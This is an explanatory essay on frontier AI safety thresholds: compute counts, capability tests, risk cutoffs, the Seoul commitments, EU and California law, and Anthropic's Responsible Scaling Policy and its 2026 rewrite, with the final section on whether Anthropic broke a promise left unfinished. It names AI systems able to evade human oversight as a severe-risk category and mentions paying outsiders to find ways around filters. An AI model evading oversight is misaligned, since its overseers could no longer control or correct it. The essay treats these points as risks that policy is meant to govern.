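# Setting acceptable limits for AI systems: what to measure, where to draw the line and how to enforce it

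## What a limit on an AI system is made of

A limit on an AI system is a rule that ties a measurement to a consequence. If a model scores above a certain value on a certain test, its developer must take, or refrain from, some action. Testers already produce plenty of measurements, but a measurement becomes a limit only when someone sets the value and the consequence in advance. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because the skills that make these models useful to a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

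A metric is a quantity that is measured, and a threshold is a value of that metric set in advance. Setting a limit involves four choices: what to measure, where to draw the line, what happens when a model crosses it, and who makes these decisions and checks the result.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Its staff build 100 practice networks, each resembling the computer system of a mid-sized firm. The metric is the number of networks the model can break into without human help, and the company draws the line at 15. Above that, it will sell access only to customers whose identity and profession it has checked, and it will monitor what they do. The company wrote the test and picked the number, and an outside laboratory repeats the test before release. The model breaks into 22 networks, so the access checks apply.

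### What to measure

Even a simple count depends on smaller decisions, such as how long the model may keep trying. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattack skills based on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It fixes the budget for each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without a fixed budget the threshold would be ambiguous, because a model that never completes the attack with 100 million tokens may well complete it with more.

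The invented company measured what its model can do, but it could have used a cruder measure or one closer to the harm itself. Thresholds are named after the type of measure they use.

A compute threshold applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can forecast that number early and measure it easily. Compute is a proxy for capability and, less directly, for risk, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.

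A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires stated safeguards, such as filters, access checks, monitoring and protection against theft. The line at 15 networks is an example. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute, but still an imperfect one, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

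Risk thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm directly instead of using proxies. A company might promise, for instance, that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.2 percentage points. This is the quantity people care about, but no test can measure it directly.

A red line is a capability or use that is prohibited whatever the safeguards or benefits, because no precaution is judged good enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose drafters chose to prohibit a danger instead of managing it. The term is also used more loosely. When Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, welcomed the "red lines" that companies had agreed to set in 2024, the phrase referred to points at which AI becomes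 too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Under the definitions here, those are capability or risk thresholds, because a developer with adequate safeguards could continue.

### Where to draw the line

Any line produces two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, a model crosses the line although it would have done no harm, and the developer pays for safeguards that prevent nothing. In a miss, a model stays below the line and harm follows. Lowering the line from 15 networks to 5 would bring fewer misses and more false alarms. A bad proxy brings more of both: under a compute threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, small models with dangerous abilities can escape attention while large harmless ones swamp the evaluators. (The Forum is an industry body.)

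How many false alarms are worth putting up with depends on what each mistake costs, and a short piece of arithmetic gives the answer. Suppose the access checks cost an amount C, counting staff time and lost sales, and suppose they would prevent a loss L, say an attack that halts a payment network. Let p be the probability that the loss happens without them. Imposing the checks costs C for certain. Skipping them costs p × L on average. The checks are worth imposing when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

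p > C / L.

If a round of checks costs $2 million (C) and the loss it could prevent is $1 billion (L), the cutoff is 0.2%, or one chance in 500. A company that acts exactly at the cutoff will, on average, run 499 unneeded rounds of checks for each one that prevents a loss. It still breaks even, because 500 rounds cost $1 billion, the same as the loss they prevent. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the cutoff is wrong.

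Converting the 0.2% probability into a limit on the test score requires an estimate of how the chance of the big attack rises with the score. If that chance reaches about 0.2% when a model can break into 15 practice networks, the limit should be 15. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies follow roughly this order: state the tolerable risk, use it to help choose the capability at which safeguards begin, and then rely mainly on capability tests when making decisions.

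The formula assumes that the checks stop every such attack. If they stop only half, the cutoff doubles to 0.4%. The formula also assumes that a dollar lost in a catastrophe matters as much as a dollar spent on payroll. Anyone who thinks some losses are beyond repair will want to act at a lower probability than C/L.

The larger difficulty is that people dispute both p and L. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of the attack at 1% and another at 0.05%. The first expects the checks to save $10 million and the second expects them to save $500,000, so they give opposite advice about the same model with the same test score. There is little evidence to settle the dispute, for reasons Koessler and colleagues list: few past incidents, a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and knowledge split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence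 on who might misuse them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues add that, for catastrophic risks, experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the values that go into them.

Financial losses are no easier to agree on. Anterola and colleagues needed a figure for the harm that cybercrime already does. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best treated as a lower bound. A worldwide estimate from early 2026 is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. If the loss L is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the cutoff. Where the loss includes deaths, somebody must also put a value on a life and decide how much future generations count. Koessler and colleagues concede that these judgments are difficult, but observe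 that companies already make them implicitly each time they decide to release a model. That seems right, so declining to write down a number would not avoid these judgments.

### What crossing the line sets off

A threshold can trigger closer scrutiny, trigger safeguards or stop a release. People often misunderstand each other when they argue about thresholds because they have different consequences in mind. In the example, the company might send any model that breaks into at least 5 networks to outside specialists for a longer examination. At 15 networks, it would also introduce the access checks. If the specialists found that impostors could still get past the checks too easily, the company would delay the release.

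The more expensive the action a threshold triggers, the higher the threshold should be. A longer examination is cheap, so a rough proxy is enough to trigger one and false alarms hardly matter. If cancelling a release would cost $400 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, it makes sense only when the probability of the same billion-dollar loss is still above 40% with safeguards in place. The risk left over after safeguards is called residual risk. Many company policies follow this sequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as built largely on "if-then commitments", in which a test of capabilities is followed by safeguards and then by either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

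Koessler and colleagues recommend a different use for each metric. Compute should serve as an initial filter, because it is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Capability should be used to trigger safeguards. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis for deciding when a developer needs more safeguards if they were reliable. Until they are, they should inform those decisions but not determine them.

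A stop of this kind differs from a red line in that the developer can lift it, by building better safeguards and testing again.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally supported separate thresholds for scrutiny, safeguards, deployment and pausing development. Most also thought that a company that breaches a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform key stakeholders, but participants did not agree on what else it should do. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and its designers acknowledge that the questions may have led participants to assume they are.

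### Who decides and who checks

In the example, the company pays the $2 million, but other people would bear most of the billion-dollar loss. If the company expects to bear only 2% of that loss, or $20 million, its own cutoff rises from 0.2% to 10%. This can happen without any dishonesty, and it is the main reason it matters who sets the cutoff. The same incentive applies to risk estimates, since a company facing a risk threshold gains from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define tolerable risk. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted neither companies nor governments to set thresholds alone.

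The best-known international attempt to set limits let companies choose their own. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

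The voluntary commitments in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) leave two of the four choices, the metric and the line, to each company. A company can define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting of use or other factors, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The commitments are firmest on the consequence. A company is to go ahead only if it judges that residual risk would stay below its threshold, and "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The company also judges whether it has crossed its own line, although it should "consider" the results of outside evaluations.

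To fill the gap, 27 nations and the European Union agreed a day later to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to be discussed before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said AI systems could pose severe risks if they could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if they could evade human oversight, but gave no numerical threshold for either capability. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had yet published a single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds.

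The companies' own record is mixed. Four more firms joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published the promised framework by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold and test procedure for every developer, with each free to be stricter, but no such minimum exists. On 9 November 2026 ten AI companies and six countries signed a new declaration in Paris that promises shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that it has no shared risk limits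 and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

### Five views

Behind the missing agreement lie at least five views of what a limit should rest on.

- Limits should start from training compute, because anyone can measure it early and it tells regulators where to look.
- Limits should track what a model can do, because capability is the closest thing to danger that a test can capture.
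- Limits should follow from expected harm, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, because harm is the reason for having limits at all.
- Developers should have to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, because no fixed number fits every system.
- Governments should prohibit some capabilities and uses outright, because no safeguard or benefit could justify them.

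A person can hold several of these views at once, as Koessler and colleagues do with the first three. The views differ on how to set an acceptable level of risk, whether methods from aviation or nuclear power apply to AI, and how far to trust test results. They also differ on who should choose when people disagree about what to monitor, what to learn from the numeric limits already applied to AI systems, and what should happen to a developer whose model exceeds a limit.

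## The view that limits should start from training compute

The basic argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training starts, because it has to rent or buy the chips first. A regulator can therefore ask questions at that stage, whereas capability tests show what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, when a thief could already copy it.

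Tests also find only the dangers that their designers thought to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute partly for this reason, because a count of operations works even if nobody has predicted how the model will fail. A compute threshold is also easier for small developers, since a startup can check whether the rules apply to it by doing a multiplication. Under a capability threshold, it may have to run the tests just to find out. Few companies would need to do more than the multiplication, because only a handful can afford a frontier training run, and those only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

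### The multiplication

For most language models, training compute is close to

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six.

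Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it places stricter duties on the model's provider. This model used 3.6 times that amount. In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The same model reaches 36% of that threshold, and its developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to meet it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

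Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N in the formula counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text, which is below both thresholds.

An outsider can reach the same total from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 104 days. Someone who knows how many chips the company has and how long they were busy can tell whether its declared figure is plausible.

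So far this check is mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, came somewhat closer to an independent check. It required reports not only from developers but also from cloud companies that hosted clusters with very fast internal networks and speeds above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 operations in three days and 10^26 in a month.

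### What the count is for

Most defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that a model below the line is safe or that one above it is dangerous. Koessler and colleagues argue that capability thresholds can serve as a "risk acceptance criterion", the risk-management term for a condition under which an organisation accepts a risk, but that compute thresholds can't. Two companies might each train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and create very different risks if one puts its model behind filters and identity checks while the other publishes its model for anyone to download.

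Regulators can use training compute to decide where to look first, and a rough proxy is enough for that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a report by experts, treats every such threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. It notes that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold divides developers into two groups. This partly answers Hooker (2024), who asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether any particular amount of compute changes a model's risk. Supporters of using compute as a first filter can concede that none does, because their case requires only that risk tends to rise with compute. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were split even on this use.

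Some people want to use training compute to decide what is allowed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them give numbers, and all four would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. These caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, at 10^22 or 10^25, above which training would need a licence or monitoring. The proposals have different aims, which partly explains why their caps differ by a factor of a thousand, but that is still a very wide range for a limit on which models may be trained.

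### What the count misses

Even a compute threshold used as a filter must cover the right models, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train today, twice the EU threshold, would take 5 × 10^24 in two years, half the threshold, and would be just as dangerous.

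Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early critique, pointed out that a threshold gives developers near it a reason to use less compute. Startups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from the best chips have to use less anyway, and many of the methods they need are free to read online.

Total training compute can also miss large gains from later training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. California's law counts this later training toward the total, but at that ratio a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 operations would rise to at most 9.9 × 10^24. It would still fall below the EU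 line, though it might have become much better at mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace can't last once reasoning training dominates the budget, because the whole budget would then have to grow tenfold every few months. But if reinforcement learning keeps yielding more ability per operation than pretraining, simply adding the compute for the two will become a steadily worse guide to a model's ability.

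A finished model can also do more if its user lets it work for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing regimes and finds that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on compute used when the model runs. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 8 × 10^19 operations to spend 100 million tokens on one cyberattack, the budget that Anterola and colleagues propose for their test. That is less than a four-hundred-thousandth of its training compute. No plausible training threshold would distinguish a model given this budget from one without it. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds remain a useful first screen but can't govern what happens after training.

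A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 operations, about a tenth of the EU threshold, even if training its teacher took far more than the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways around a threshold, along with fine-tuning an existing model and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries.

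### Too many models above one line, too few above the other

These objections all concern models that fall below the threshold, whereas the EU worries about ordinary models rising above it. The AI Act reserves its systemic-risk duties for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the frontier advances, but the compute threshold used to represent it is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compute for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP in a little over three years, and more and more ordinary models pass the EU threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

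The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* made this complaint themselves. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the Act. In a statement published alongside the final text in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. The line of 10^25 may have been right when it applied to a handful of models, they wrote, but it could soon cover hundreds. They asked the Commission to use the tools it has:

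- update the threshold;
- give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk;
- explore thresholds based on something other than compute, including capabilities;
- announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

The Commission's research service published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still gave the EU's training compute threshold as 10^25.

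The United States is having the same argument about a threshold it has not yet adopted. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written and that would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. One of the best arguments for compute thresholds is that they spare small developers, who find the fixed costs of compliance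 hardest to bear. Sacks's complaint implies that a fixed threshold will stop sparing them as training runs grow.

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 makes it harder to defend the obvious remedy of raising the compute threshold. The company said that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, and added that this looked like bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

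Even so, most of that year's models from a leading developer would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If frontier models range from below 10^26 to about 10^27, a threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would miss many of them. Lowering it enough to cover them all would also include many models that are nowhere near the frontier. I think the most serious objection to using compute alone is that no threshold avoids both problems.

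### Moving the line, or measuring something else

Regulators can at least keep the threshold current, as the Center for Data Innovation urges in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold and add new benchmarks by a delegated act, without taking a new law through the full Parliament. California's procedure is slower. An earlier version of its bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but an analysis by the California Assembly shows that amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the listing for the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

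Limits can also depend on the company's revenue. Most of the duties in California's law apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This protects small firms however training runs change, but because a developer must meet both tests, the revenue test can only exclude developers who meet the compute test. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a highly efficient model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, below the compute threshold, would be exempt from most of the duties for that model.

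The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of compute. The bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Efficiency gains are less likely to exempt a large laboratory under this definition than under a compute threshold, because it will usually spend the savings on its next model. But a small team could distil a dangerous model for less than $5 million and so avoid coverage. The Reason Foundation worries that each state will write a different definition and developers will have to comply with a dozen of them.

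The newest proposal still focuses on pretraining but measures its result. In a November 2026 article quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

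A better training method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations does not. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz therefore considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, though not clearly the right one. Pachocki suggests that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

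Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and a cap on pretraining would push developers to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Loss also lacks much of what made compute attractive, because a developer can only forecast it before training and an outsider can't work it out from a count of chips.

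Measures of pretraining can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and became visible only when someone tested the finished models.

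## The view that limits should track what a model can do

Most frontier developers already set their limits by testing finished models. METR compared twelve company safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them, according to Anterola and colleagues. Nine also had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The thresholds are usually part of an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer will put certain safeguards in place before going further.

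### Building an if-then commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its rules on biological weapons show how a developer structures such a commitment.

The developer begins by naming a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. It reaches the higher one if it can do the work of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team with no AI newer than 2023 would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Because the comparison is with 2023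 AI, a model can reach the higher threshold even if a rival's model can already do the same work.

Next the developer chooses tests. Nobody can check directly whether a biology graduate could make a weapon with the model's help, so testers need substitutes. In quick tests, the model answers biology questions. Slower tests measure uplift by comparing how far one group of people gets in laboratory work with the model's help and how far another group gets in the same work without it.

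The developer also needs a warning level below the dangerous one, because models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. A company that tests every three months would then have about three chances to notice that its models had passed the warning level before they reached the dangerous one.

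A buffer works only if the testers know where it starts. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its methods. In the same update it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

Finally, the developer sets the safeguards. At the lower biology threshold, Anthropic promises AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Filters check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material, with exemptions for users the company trusts. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It turned these protections on for the relevant models in May 2025.

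### Why measure ability?

Supporters argue that compute thresholds can miss abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning, distillation or a generous budget for each task. A test of the finished model will detect these abilities, provided the testers give it the time and tools that an attacker would. Someone who wants to make a weapon cares about what the model can help with, and a good capability test measures roughly that.

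Ability is also easier to establish than risk, which depends on would-be attackers and society's defences as well as on the model. To measure ability, a tester needs only the model, a set of tasks and a budget, and another laboratory can repeat the work if it has the same tasks. Outsiders often can't repeat it now because companies rely on their own unpublished tests, a practice that Anterola and colleagues criticise, but a company could share those tests with an auditor. It couldn't tell the auditor how many would-be poisoners there are in the world, because it doesn't know.

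If-then commitments also have the political advantage that people who disagree about what future models will be able to do can make the same promise. Someone who doubts that any model will ever help with a biological weapon gives up nothing by promising safeguards for a model that does. Developers also don't have to pay for expensive safeguards until their models need them.

Two and a half years after adopting its policy, Anthropic (2026) credited it with several effects. Having to meet its own ASL-3 standard before launching more capable models pushed the company to build better filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, and other companies might have built such filters anyway,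 but the frameworks and laws are public.

### Three companies and one danger

Similar frameworks can contain very different thresholds. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues set out what three leading developers had written about cyberattacks.

OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has two levels. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful security flaws automatically. A model counts as "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. It also counts as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a user gives it only a broad goal.

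Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Until February 2026 its policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided. A rewrite that month dropped the category, and version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, doesn't restore it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company gave no reason and suggest it may have concluded that cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harm on the order of a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which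 is a very high bar for a cyberattack.

Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold close enough to turn into a common minimum, since both concern large-scale attacks on defended targets. But the two depend on different evidence. A model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company by itself meets OpenAI's High level, while Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much extra damage would follow. That damage might be small if criminal gangs already had plenty of people who could break into networks but too few to launder money. The model would then have crossed only OpenAI's threshold. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

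These differences can determine whether a test result obliges a company to act. In an April 2026 comparison using tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10. Only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold, so such a result could oblige it to tighten its safeguards, while Anthropic's scaling policy required no response. Ten runs is a small sample, but the companies' obligations would have differed even if the scores had been equal. Anthropic continued to test its models for cyber skills and was free to restrict them, but if-then commitments are supposed to reduce that kind of discretion.

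### When models got close to the line

One reason Anthropic gave for its rewrite, announced on 24 February 2026, was that capability levels fixed in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases a model had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether the model had passed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Current models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model that passes may only know what is in textbooks. A model that fails a basic biology test probably can't guide anyone through making a weapon, so the quick tests are much more informative while models fail them than after they start to pass. Anthropic calls the period after models start to pass a "zone of ambiguity".

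Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to help settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies are slow enough that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the newest models at the end of a six-month study will have about three times the effective compute of the one it examined.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for models that do AI research. It had promised extra safety work once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later the rewrite removed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's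 February case on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case relied on a survey about the use of the model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing meant it provided little evidence.

When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, so the model was still protected. The uncertainty did more harm to Anthropic's efforts to persuade others. The company had planned to use the crossing of a threshold as evidence that governments and competitors should act, but this evidence was weak when it couldn't tell whether its model had crossed one.

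A stricter definition would remove some of the ambiguity. In the invented example of the 100 practice networks, if the limit is 15, a model that breaks into 22 has clearly crossed it. Anthropic had trouble because it had described an ability in words and then had to decide whether a set of test scores demonstrated it. A company can avoid this by making a particular score the threshold, but then it must justify the score, which nobody can yet do for biology. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum for biological risk, they found too little evidence to support a number. Better wording therefore won't resolve the ambiguity in biology, which comes mostly from ignorance about how test scores relate to real weapons.

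### Why Anthropic stopped promising to meet the levels alone

Ambiguity was only one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy. The old version's later thresholds would have required safeguards that Anthropic now thinks a single company may be unable to provide. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became that capable. It says that governments instead moved slowly and that American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

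Anthropic also argues that a promise to hold back can do harm when only one developer makes it. If Anthropic paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

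Anthropic divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, including a "strong argument" from each developer that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

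Anthropic still makes a conditional promise to delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. The promise applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up.

A company that adopted a strict compute cap or risk threshold by itself would face the same pressure, so the argument about competitors is not really an objection to measuring capability. Anterola and colleagues see the problem as a reason for common minimum thresholds, so that no developer gains by setting its threshold higher than everyone else's.

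### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Critics read this as a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. On that reading, Anthropic withdrew the promise just as its models were nearing the point where it might have had to stop.

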